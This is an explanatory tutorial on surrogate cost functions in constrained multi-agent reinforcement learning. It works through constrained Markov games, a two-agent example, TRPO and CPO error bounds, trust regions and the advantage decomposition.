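# Surrogate cost functions for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning

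## The problem: shared reward, separate budgets and costs that are expensive to measure

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In the multi-agent version, several agents act in the same environment at once. In the constrained version, the agents also incur costs, for example for collisions or energy use, and the long-run total of each cost must stay under a limit. A surrogate cost function uses data from the agents' current behaviour to estimate how such a total would change if they behaved differently. Algorithms use this estimate because the only sure way to find the real total is to run the new behaviour and add up the costs.

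The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for not subtracting the costs from the reward to get a single number to maximise. If a collision carries a penalty of 100, an agent that expects more than 100 in extra reward from colliding will still collide. A badly scaled penalty or a poor estimate of future reward can lead to the same result. A budget instead rules out some behaviours altogether, and the agents look for the highest reward among those that remain.

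### The constrained Markov game

The formal model used here comes from Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, the paper that introduced the algorithm MACPO. A constrained Markov game has these parts:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to $n$;
- a set of states $s$, each a full description of the environment at one moment;
- for each agent $i$ a set of actions $a^i$, which together make up the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$;
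- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a distribution for the starting state;
- a reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, one number that the whole team shares;
- for each agent $i$ one or more cost functions $C^i_j(s, a^i)$, each with its own budget $c^i_j$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks whatever happens $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$.

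A cost function can be quite crude. For one of the simulated robots that Gu and colleagues built for their tests, the cost is 1 at any step where the robot comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or falls over, and 0 otherwise.

Agent $i$'s policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid s)$ is the probability with which it picks each action in each state. The joint policy collects all of these:

$$\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^i(a^i \mid s).$$

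Because the joint policy is a product of the agents' individual policies, the agents choose independently given the state. If two agents each go forward with probability 0.5, they both go forward a quarter of the time. Such a policy cannot make them go forward together half the time and never alone unless the state includes a signal for when to go.

Running a joint policy produces a return and, for each cost function, a true cost:

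$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big], \qquad J^i_j(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C^i_j(s_t, a^i_t)\Big] \le c^i_j.$$

The agents' task is to make $J$ as large as possible while every one of the inequalities on the right holds. A joint policy that meets them all is feasible. Budgets need reading on the discounted scale: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. They also apply to an expectation, so a feasible policy can overshoot its budget in some runs provided that others make up for it. (Limits on the average cost per step, or on the probability of exceeding a total, are also in use, and Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set the three forms side by side.)

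Giving each agent its own costs and budgets is a modelling choice, and a good deal of recent work uses a shared constraint instead. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) has a single cost that depends on the joint action and a single budget for the team, and Patel and Truong (2026) use a similar setup in *Co2PO*. In *Who Bears the Burden?*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that a shared constraint leaves open which agent should act to satisfy it. In their example, two delivery robots approach a narrow corridor, one of them with an urgent package. Either can avoid the collision by waiting, and the constraint is equally satisfied whichever of them does. Separate budgets assign responsibility beforehand, but someone has to choose a sensible budget for every agent. Even with separate budgets, the problem doesn't split into $n$ independent ones.

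### Why one agent's cost depends on the others

The cost $C^i_j(s, a^i)$ depends only on the state and agent $i$'s own action, so the other agents' actions at the same time step do not affect it. But every agent's action at time $t$ influences the state at time $t+1$, and so can affect the costs other agents incur then. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. The other cars may be in no immediate danger of hitting a pedestrian, but the disrupted traffic can create hazards for them a little later.

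*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar structure for networks of agents such as wireless transmitters. Each agent has its own constraint, which depends on its local state and action, while its neighbours' states affect its next local state.

Some hazards are hard to express in this form. Gu and colleagues also mention two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. The harm comes from both simultaneous actions together, so a function of one car's action can't capture it. The model has to record the crash in the next state and assign the cost there, one step late. Gu and colleagues' own wall-and-toppling cost has the same problem, because it depends on where the robot's torso is after the step, and several agents move different parts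 of the robot.

### A two-agent example

A game with two decisions is enough to show the indirect effect, and small enough to work through by hand.

In the start state, only agent 1 has a real choice. It enters with probability $p$, which earns the team a reward $r$; otherwise the episode ends. After entry, only agent 2 has a real choice. It acts riskily with probability $q$, at a cost of 1, or carefully with probability $1-q$, at a cost of $k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. Then the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9, and only agent 2 has a budget.

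Agent 2 pays nothing in the start state. It reaches the second state with probability $p$, and its expected cost there is $q \cdot 1 + (1-q)k$. That payment comes one step into the episode, so the discount factor applies once:

$$J_{\text{cost}}(p, q) = 0.9\,p\,\big(q + (1-q)k\big).$$

With $p = q = 0.5$ and $k = 0$ this comes to 0.225.

Now suppose agent 1 starts to enter every time, because entering earns reward. Agent 2's cost doubles to 0.45. If its budget is between 0.225 and 0.45, agent 2 goes from complying to violating without changing its own policy. The parameter $k$ controls how much agent 2 can do about this. At $k = 0$, it can always bring its cost down to zero by being careful. At $k = 1$, careful and risky behavior have the same cost, the formula reduces to $0.9p$, and whether agent 2 stays within its budget depends entirely on agent 1.

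This optimisation problem is easy, at least when $k = 0$, because agent 2 could be careful every time without affecting the reward. The example is useful for checking whether a cost estimate is right, since the exact cost is always available.

### Values and advantages

The surrogates rest on three standard quantities, which exist for the reward and, in the same form, for every cost. The value $V$ of a state is the expected discounted total from that state onwards under the current joint policy. The action value $Q$ is the same total when the agents first take a given joint action and only then follow the policy. The advantage $A$ is the difference. For the reward:

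$$V_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, \mathbf{a}_0 = \mathbf{a}\Big],$$

$$A_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s, \mathbf{a}) - V_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s).$$

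For agent $i$'s $j$-th cost, $C^i_j$ takes the place of $R$:

$$V^i_{j,\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C^i_j(s_t, a^i_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q^i_{j,\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C^i_j(s_t, a^i_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, \mathbf{a}_0 = \mathbf{a}\Big],$$

$$A^i_{j,\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q^i_{j,\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s, \mathbf{a}) - V^i_{j,\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s).$$

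The last of these is the joint cost advantage, which measures how much more cost than average follows when the agents take joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. Gu and colleagues use the marginal cost advantage $A^i_{j,\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s, a^i)$, which averages the joint advantage over the other agents' current behavior, so the only action it depends on is agent $i$'s.

In the example, with $p = q = 0.5$ and $k = 0$, agent 2's cost has these values:

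| State | Value | Joint action | Action value | Joint cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.225 | agent 1 enters | 0.45 | +0.225 |
| Start | 0.225 | agent 1 stays out | 0 | −0.225 |
| After entry | 0.5 | agent 2 acts riskily | 1 | +0.5 |
| After entry | 0.5 | agent 2 acts carefully | 0 | −0.5 |

The value of the start state equals the true cost. In each state, the advantages average to zero under the current policy, by definition. Agent 1's entry has a positive advantage for agent 2's cost, although agent 2 has done nothing yet. It also has a positive advantage for the team's reward, $+0.5r$, so increasing the reward and reducing the cost require opposite changes to agent 1's policy.

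### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Estimates made from the current policy's data get worse as the new policy moves away from it, so the algorithms need a measure of distance. Two are common. For two probability distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ over the same actions, the total variation distance is

$$D_{TV}(\mu, \nu) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |\mu(a) - \nu(a)|,$$

which is the largest disagreement between the two about the probability of any set of actions. The KL divergence is

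$$D_{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \nu) = \sum_a \mu(a) \log \frac{\mu(a)}{\nu(a)},$$

the average, over actions drawn from $\mu$, of the logarithm of how much likelier $\mu$ makes them than $\nu$ does.

If agent 1 goes from entering with probability 0.5 to entering with probability 0.6, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the KL divergence (current policy first, natural logarithm) is about 0.020. If it goes all the way to 1, the total variation distance is 0.5 but the KL divergence is infinite, because the new policy never stays out and the current one does so half the time. Gu and colleagues put the current policy first in the KL divergence. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), the main single-agent forerunner of MACPO, puts the new policy first. The order matters, but only slightly for small changes.

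Limiting KL divergence also limits total variation. Achiam and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, and *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses the looser $D_{TV}^2 \le D_{KL}$. Because the agents choose their actions independently given the state, the KL divergence between two joint policies in a state is the sum of the agents' individual divergences, so an algorithm can give each agent its own allowance. The divergence varies from state to state. The theory mostly uses the largest value over all states, while practical algorithms use the average over the states that the current policy visits.

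### Why algorithms don't optimise the true cost directly

Ideally, each update would pick, from the joint policies close to the current one, the policy with the highest return whose true costs all fit their budgets. Achiam and colleagues write down this update for a single agent but do not use it, because it requires checking the constraints for every policy under consideration. Those checks need the costs of other policies, but the data come from the current one.

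Fresh runs of each candidate would settle this, but many would be needed. In the example, with $p = q = 0.5$ and $k = 0$, a run has a cost of 0.9 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Estimating the mean to within a standard error of 0.01 takes about 1,500 runs for a single candidate, even though the game has only two decisions. Trying eleven settings of each probability gives 121 candidates. Ten agents with one such probability each would have about 26 billion. Testing a bad candidate can also do the harm that the budget is meant to prevent. Achiam and colleagues, for example, consider an industrial robot arm that could damage the plant or injure people while it learns.

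A candidate policy's cost can also be estimated by reweighting old runs, but the estimate becomes much less reliable as agents are added. The method multiplies the cost of each recorded run by the ratio of the run's probability under the candidate to its probability under the current policy. The result is right on average, but the ratio is a product over every choice that every agent made. Suppose each choice is between two actions and the candidate shifts each from 50–50 to 60–40, a modest change. With 5 agents and 20 steps there are 100 choices, and by the usual rule of thumb the reweighted runs are about as informative as one fiftieth as many fresh runs. With 20 agents and the same 20 steps, the fraction falls to about one in 6.5 million.

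The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. With $n$ agents and two actions each, every state has $2^n$ joint actions. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) use this case in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to show how badly some methods scale. With twenty agents, a table of joint cost advantages like the one above would need over a million entries for each state, and most of those joint actions would never occur in the data.

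The problem would be hard even with an exact formula for the true cost. Dai and colleagues note that in general both the objective and the constraints are non-convex in the policy parameters and that finding the global optimum is NP-hard, so they aim for a stationary point instead. Even the two-agent example is non-convex. The settings $p = 1$, $q = 0.25$ and $p = 0.25$, $q = 1$ both cost 0.225 (again with $k = 0$), but the point halfway between them, $p = q = 0.625$, costs about 0.352. Two feasible joint policies can therefore have an infeasible average. Achiam and colleagues mention that linear programming finds the optimal constrained policy for a single agent in a small, fully known environment. Applied to a team, it would treat all the agents as one controller, and the resulting policy might require them to coordinate their random choices in a way that independent agents can't.

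Schulman and colleagues trace the difficulty to the fact that a new policy changes how often each state comes up, in a way that is hard to work out without running the policy. If the new policy is close to the old one, those frequencies should not change much, and it may be acceptable to assume they don't change at all.

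## Deriving a surrogate cost from the advantage function

This derivation treats the whole team as one decision-maker that picks a joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in each state. The argument is the same for every cost of every agent, so we omit the agent and cost indices. Let $J_C(\boldsymbol{\pi})$ be the true cost of the current joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, let $V_C$ and $A_C$ be that policy's cost value and joint cost advantage, and let $\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}$ be a candidate for the next joint policy. We start with an exact formula for the change in true cost, which requires data from the candidate. Two substitutions then turn it into an expression that an algorithm can compute from data it already has.

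### The performance difference identity

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the formula for rewards. For a cost it becomes

$$J_C(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) - J_C(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A_C(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big].$$

At each step the candidate policy takes, the advantage is how much more cost its joint action brings than the current policy would on average from the same state, measured by the current policy's value functions. The expected discounted sum of these advantages exactly equals the change in true cost.

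The proof starts from the advantage $A_C(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$, which is the average of $C_t + \gamma V_C(s_{t+1}) - V_C(s_t)$, where $C_t$ is the cost at step $t$. When we multiply this expression by $\gamma^t$ and sum over all steps, every state value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, leaving $\sum_t \gamma^t C_t - V_C(s_0)$. Under the candidate policy, the discounted sum of costs averages $J_C(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}})$. Both policies have the same distribution of starting states, so $V_C(s_0)$ averages $J_C(\boldsymbol{\pi})$.

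Grouping the sum by state instead of by time gives a more useful form. Let

$$\rho_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \boldsymbol{\pi}), \qquad \bar{A}(s) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(\mathbf{a}\mid s)\, A_C(s,\mathbf{a}).$$

The first is the visitation distribution, the discounted frequency with which a policy reaches each state. The second is the average advantage of the candidate's actions in a state. Then

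$$J_C(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) - J_C(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \sum_s \rho_{\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}}(s)\,\bar{A}(s).$$

We can check this with the two-agent game, in which agent 1 enters with probability $p$ and agent 2 then takes a costly risk with probability $q$. We set $k = 0$, so that being careful is free, and raise both probabilities from 0.5 to 0.6. The average advantage is $0.6 \times 0.225 - 0.4 \times 0.225 = 0.045$ in the start state and $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ after entry. The candidate's visitation is 1 for the start state and $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ for the state after entry. The cost therefore rises by $0.045 + 0.54 \times 0.1 = 0.099$, from 0.225 to 0.324. Calculating the new cost directly also gives $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.324$.

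### Swapping in the current policy's states

Of the two factors in the identity, $\bar{A}(s)$ causes no trouble, since an algorithm knows the candidate's action probabilities and can estimate advantages from current data. The obstacle is $\rho_{\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}}$. The surrogate cost replaces it with the current policy's visitation distribution:

$$L_C(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) = \sum_s \rho_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s)\,\bar{A}(s).$$

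This estimates the change in cost, so $J_C(\boldsymbol{\pi}) + L_C(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}})$ is the predicted cost. (Some papers include the current cost in $L$. Gu and colleagues leave it out.)

In the example, the surrogate weights the state after entry by 0.45, its weight under the current policies, instead of 0.54, its weight under the candidate. The surrogate is then $0.045 + 0.45 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and the predicted cost is 0.315, which is 0.009 too low. For any candidate with probabilities $p'$ and $q'$, the error is $0.9\,(p'-p)(q'-q)$, the discount factor times the product of the two agents' changes.

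| Candidate $(p', q')$ | Predicted cost | True cost | True minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.315 | 0.324 | +0.009 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.216 | −0.009 |
| 1, 1 | 0.675 | 0.900 | +0.225 |
| 0, 0 | −0.225 | 0 | +0.225 |

If only agent 1 changes, the state after entry comes up more often, but agent 2 behaves there as before, so the average advantage there is zero and its weight makes no difference. The prediction is wrong only when a changed action leads to a state in which behaviour has also changed. In the paper on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), Schulman and colleagues explain that, in general, the surrogate accounts for the first time the new policy departs from the old one in a run, but not for later departures. For the large changes in the last row of the table, the surrogate predicts a negative cost, although no cost in this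 game can be below zero.

For small changes, the surrogate has the right value and the right slope. When the candidate equals the current policy, $\bar{A}(s)$ is zero in every state, so $L_C$ is zero and the predicted cost is the true one. For the slope, differentiate the exact formula with respect to the candidate's parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J_C(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) = \sum_s \big(\nabla_\theta\,\rho_{\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}}(s)\big)\,\bar{A}(s) + \sum_s \rho_{\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}}(s)\,\nabla_\theta\,\bar{A}(s).$$

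At the current policy, the first sum is zero, again because every $\bar{A}(s)$ is zero, and the second is the gradient of the surrogate. The shift in visitation that the swap leaves out therefore has no first-order effect at this policy. In the example, the true cost and the surrogate both have slope 0.45 in $p$ and 0.45 in $q$.

A small enough step that lowers the surrogate therefore lowers the true cost. As Schulman and colleagues point out for rewards, this result doesn't tell us how small the step must be. Some recent guarantees have the same limitation. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses the same surrogates for problems where no cost is allowed, and proves for its practical update that some sufficiently short step in the chosen direction reduces the cost.

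### Probability ratios

The surrogate still averages over the candidate's actions, and the recorded actions came from the current policy. Weighting each recorded action by a probability ratio corrects for this:

$$\bar{A}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}\sim\boldsymbol{\pi}}\big[r(s,\mathbf{a})\,A_C(s,\mathbf{a})\big], \qquad r(s,\mathbf{a}) = \frac{\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(\mathbf{a}\mid s)}{\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{a}\mid s)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\bar\pi^i(a^i\mid s)}{\pi^i(a^i\mid s)}.$$

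This step is exact on average if the current policy has a nonzero probability of taking each action that the candidate might take. To estimate $L_C$, an algorithm computes $\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_t\, A_t$ for each recorded run, where $r_t$ and $A_t$ are the ratio and the advantage at step $t$, and averages the results over runs.

The example has three kinds of run. In half of the runs, agent 1 stays out, and each run contributes $0.8 \times (-0.225) = -0.18$. In a quarter, agent 1 enters and agent 2 takes the risk, and each run contributes $1.2 \times 0.225 + 0.9 \times 1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.81$. In the remaining quarter, agent 1 enters and agent 2 is careful, and each run contributes $1.2 \times 0.225 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = -0.09$. The weighted average is 0.09, as before.

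Reweighting whole runs would multiply the ratios of both steps, giving a risky run the weight $1.2 \times 1.2 = 1.44$ and the exact cost, $0.25 \times 1.44 \times 0.9 = 0.324$. The surrogate drops the ratios of all earlier steps, which accounts for the whole 0.009 difference but makes the estimate much less noisy. In the earlier case of 20 agents shifting from 50–50 to 60–40, a single step's ratio has only 20 factors, so the effective sample size is about 46% of the actual one instead of one part in 6.5 million.

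### Estimating advantages with a critic

So far the advantages have been exact. In practice an algorithm trains a critic, usually a neural network, to predict the cost value of each state. Call its prediction $\hat{V}$. One recorded step then gives a rough estimate of the advantage of the joint action taken, the temporal-difference residual

$$u_t = C_t + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t).$$

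The critic takes only the state as input, so nobody has to fill in a table with an entry for every possible joint action.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine the residuals of successive steps:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, u_{t+l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is the single residual, which has little noise but is biased by the critic's errors. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the discounted costs that followed minus $\hat{V}(s_t)$. The gradient is then correct on average however inaccurate the critic is, but the estimate is noisy because it includes the randomness of every later step. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 reduces the bias from the critic but increases the noise.

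If the critic in the example estimates the start state's value correctly but estimates 0.3 instead of 0.5 for the state after entry, then with $\lambda = 0$ the surrogate for the move to 0.6 falls from 0.09 to 0.072, and the predicted cost falls from 0.315 to 0.297. The prediction is now 0.027 below the true cost, three times the earlier gap of 0.009. The surrogate's slope in $p$ is 0.27 instead of 0.45, so it no longer matches the true cost even for tiny steps and understates by 40% how much agent 1's entering adds to agent 2's cost. With $\lambda = 1$, the average surrogate is 0.09 again.

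(These figures use $r_t - 1$ in place of $r_t$, as Achiam and colleagues do in their main theorem. With exact advantages this changes nothing on average. With a faulty critic it keeps the surrogate at zero when the policy doesn't change.)

Achiam and colleagues, who developed constrained policy optimization (CPO), needed different values of $\lambda$ for rewards and costs. They used 0.95 for the reward. For the cost, $\lambda = 1$ made no difference in the simplest environments, but in the higher-dimensional ones it caused large overestimates of the cost gradient's magnitude, which led to unsafe steps. They settled on 0.5 there, though 0.92 worked nearly as well. With their discount factor of 0.995 and $\lambda = 0.5$, a residual ten steps later has a weight below a thousandth. Consequences that far off, including costs that one agent's action causes for another, enter the surrogate almost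 entirely through the critic.

The current cost $J_C(\boldsymbol{\pi})$ also has to be estimated from data. Even with 1,500 runs of the example, the estimate's standard error is about as large as the surrogate's error for the move to 0.6.

### Bounds on the error

With exact advantages, the error is the shift in visitation times the candidate's average advantage, summed over states:

$$J_C(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) - J_C(\boldsymbol{\pi}) - L_C(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) = \sum_s \big(\rho_{\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}}(s) - \rho_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s)\big)\,\bar{A}(s).$$

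Both factors shrink as the candidate approaches the current policy, so the error shrinks with the square of the step. Kakade and Langford turned this into a guarantee for candidates that follow the current policy with probability $1-\alpha$ and some other fixed policy with probability $\alpha$. Schulman and colleagues extended it to any stochastic policy. They bound the reward from below, and applying the result to the negative of a cost bounds the cost from above:

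$$J_C(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) \le J_C(\boldsymbol{\pi}) + L_C(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) + \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage of any joint action in any state, and $\alpha$ is now the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. Since $D_{TV}^2 \le D_{KL}$, the largest KL divergence can replace $\alpha^2$.

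CPO's bound replaces the largest distance with an average, an idea that *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* had put forward a year earlier for rewards (*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) also used it to give TRPO a worst-case guarantee). For a cost,

$$J_C(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) \le J_C(\boldsymbol{\pi}) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}}\big[\bar{A}(s)\big] + \frac{2\gamma \bar{A}_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}}\big[D_{TV}(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}},\boldsymbol{\pi})[s]\big],$$

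where $\bar{A}_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of $\bar{A}(s)$ in any state.

The normalised visitation distribution $d_{\boldsymbol{\pi}} = (1-\gamma)\,\rho_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}$ sums to 1, while TRPO's $\rho_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}$ sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$. CPO's surrogate therefore has a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in front, TRPO's has no such factor, and the two surrogates are equal. Gu and colleagues omit the factor, so their visitation distribution must be unnormalised. Kakade and Langford also normalise the values, which multiplies their advantages by $1-\gamma$. If the cost has its own discount factor, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026), the cost surrogate needs a visitation distribution built with that discount factor.

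The 4 and the 2 in front of the penalties come from something else. $\bar{A}_{\max}$ is at most $2\alpha A_{\max}$, and putting this into CPO's bound, with the largest distance in place of the average, gives TRPO's. (The restatement in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a 2 in front of a squared maximum distance. Measuring advantages by the gap between the largest and smallest in a state, for example, would justify that coefficient.)

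In the example $A_{\max} = 0.5$ and $\bar{A}_{\max} = 0.1$. Both agents shift by a total variation distance of 0.1, and the KL divergence is about 0.020 in either state. The normalised distribution puts weight 0.1 on the start state, 0.045 on the state after entry and 0.855 on the time after the episode has ended, when nothing changes. The bounds then allow these errors:

| Bound | Measure of policy change | Error allowed |
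|---|---|---|
| TRPO, total variation | largest, squared | 1.8 |
| TRPO, KL divergence | largest | 3.7 |
| CPO, total variation | average | 0.26 |
| CPO, KL divergence | square root of half the average | 0.69 |

The actual error is 0.009, and no run of this game can cost more than 0.9. TRPO's KL bound of 3.7 is about 400 times the actual error and about four times the largest possible cost, so it rules nothing out. A smaller step doesn't improve the ratio of bound to error, because both shrink with the square of the step. CPO's bound of 0.26 is below the largest possible cost, so it does rule something out, but it is still 29 times the actual error.

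Most of the slack comes from how the proofs treat visitation. They allow for the possibility that one changed action sends the rest of the run somewhere else, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the rest of the run can have nine times the weight of the current step. In this game the rest of the run is only one step. Other games can leave less slack. Kakade and Langford report that a two-state example makes their own bound exact for every $\alpha$, so a much better general bound of that form isn't available, and any improvement has to use knowledge of the particular game.

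Schulman and colleagues leave critic error out of their analysis, and Tangri and Calliess say that their own bounds and CPO's leave it out too. However, Achiam and colleagues' main theorem holds for any function in place of the true value function, if the surrogate uses single residuals and the averages over data are exact. The penalty then depends on the largest average residual. With the faulty critic above, the error allowed rises from 0.26 to 0.78. They note that the best choice would be the *candidate's* value function, which makes the surrogate exact (0.099 in the example), but learning that function for every candidate is the computation that surrogates are meant to avoid.

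### From penalty to trust region

An algorithm could apply the bounds directly, accepting a candidate policy only if its predicted cost plus the penalty is within the budget. With exact advantages and a feasible starting policy, the joint policy would remain feasible after every update. There would always be an acceptable candidate, since keeping the current policy incurs no penalty.

The trouble is how little such an algorithm could change. Give agent 2 a budget of 0.45, twice its current cost, and raise $p$ and $q$ together as far as each rule allows:

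| Rule | Largest rise in $p$ and $q$ | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate plus TRPO's KL penalty | 0.024 | 0.246 | 0.247 |
| Surrogate, average KL at most 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.387 | 0.416 |
| True cost, if it were known | 0.207 | 0.411 | 0.450 |
| Surrogate alone | 0.25 | 0.450 | 0.506 |

The penalty permits about a ninth of the rise that the budget allows. Without any safeguard, the surrogate overshoots the budget by 0.056. $\gamma = 0.9$ is a mild case because the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is only 100, compared with 40,000 at the 0.995 that Achiam and colleagues used.

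The second row is the usual compromise, a trust region. The algorithm drops the penalty and considers only candidates whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most $\delta$. Schulman and colleagues use a fixed limit instead of a smaller penalty coefficient because the theoretical coefficient makes steps tiny and a hand-picked one is hard to choose robustly. In their locomotion tests, a natural-gradient method with a fixed coefficient did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward, even with its step size tuned, whereas TRPO learned all the gaits with $\delta = 0.01$ throughout. They average the divergence over states because limiting it in every state would require an impractical number of constraints. The stricter version learned somewhat more slowly on cart-pole balancing, the one task where they could test it.

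For costs, the trust region weakens the guarantee. CPO requires the predicted cost to be within the budget $c$ and the average KL divergence to be at most $\delta$. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average total variation distance to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, and CPO's bound gives, after one update,

$$J_C(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}) \le c + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\bar{A}_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

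With the settings Achiam and colleagues used, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, the last term is about 5,600 times $\bar{A}_{\max}$. Their cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. To guarantee an overshoot of less than 10, the candidate's average cost advantage would have to stay below 0.0018 in every state. In their two simplest tasks, the constrained cost nevertheless settled almost exactly at its limit. This is evidence that the surrogate worked well in those tasks, though the result could not have been predicted from the formula.

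So $\delta$ is a tuning parameter, and a value that is safe in one situation may not be in another. In the table, $\delta = 0.01$ keeps agent 2 within a budget of 0.45. With a budget of 0.39, the same candidate would still pass because its predicted cost is 0.387, but it would exceed the budget by about 0.026. Agents on a team also share the limit, so if ten agents all change by the same small amount, each can move only about a third as far as one agent moving alone.

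## Dividing a joint surrogate among agents

The joint surrogate scores a joint policy, but each agent chooses only its own policy. An algorithm therefore has to work out how much of a predicted change in cost comes from each agent, and the agents' effects often don't add up. Suppose two cars meet at a crossing, each goes with probability 0.5, and the cost is 1 if both go (ignoring discounting). The expected cost is 0.25. If one car starts to go every time, the expected cost rises by 0.25. If both do, it rises by 0.75, which is 0.25 more than the two separate effects combined.

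### The advantage decomposition

Kuba and colleagues handle this by putting the agents in an order and measuring what each agent's action adds, given the actions of the agents before it. Number the agents by their place in the order, and let $\mathbf{a}^{1:m}$ be the actions of the first $m$. Averaging the action value over the current policies of all later agents gives

$$Q^{1:m}(s, \mathbf{a}^{1:m}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}^{m+1:n}\sim\boldsymbol{\pi}}\big[Q_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s, \mathbf{a})\big].$$

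Agent $m$'s conditional advantage is the change in this average when its action becomes known:

$$A^m(s, \mathbf{a}^{1:m-1}, a^m) = Q^{1:m}(s, \mathbf{a}^{1:m}) - Q^{1:m-1}(s, \mathbf{a}^{1:m-1}).$$

(The superscript refers to the agent that acts, which need not be the agent that bears the cost.) The decomposition lemma states that these terms add up to the joint advantage:

$$A_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A^m(s, \mathbf{a}^{1:m-1}, a^m).$$

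We can prove this by writing out the sum as $(Q^{1} - V) + (Q^{1:2} - Q^{1}) + \dots + (Q - Q^{1:n-1})$. The first bracket contains $V$ because averaging over every agent's action gives the state value. The last contains $Q$ because no agents remain to average over. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving $Q - V$.

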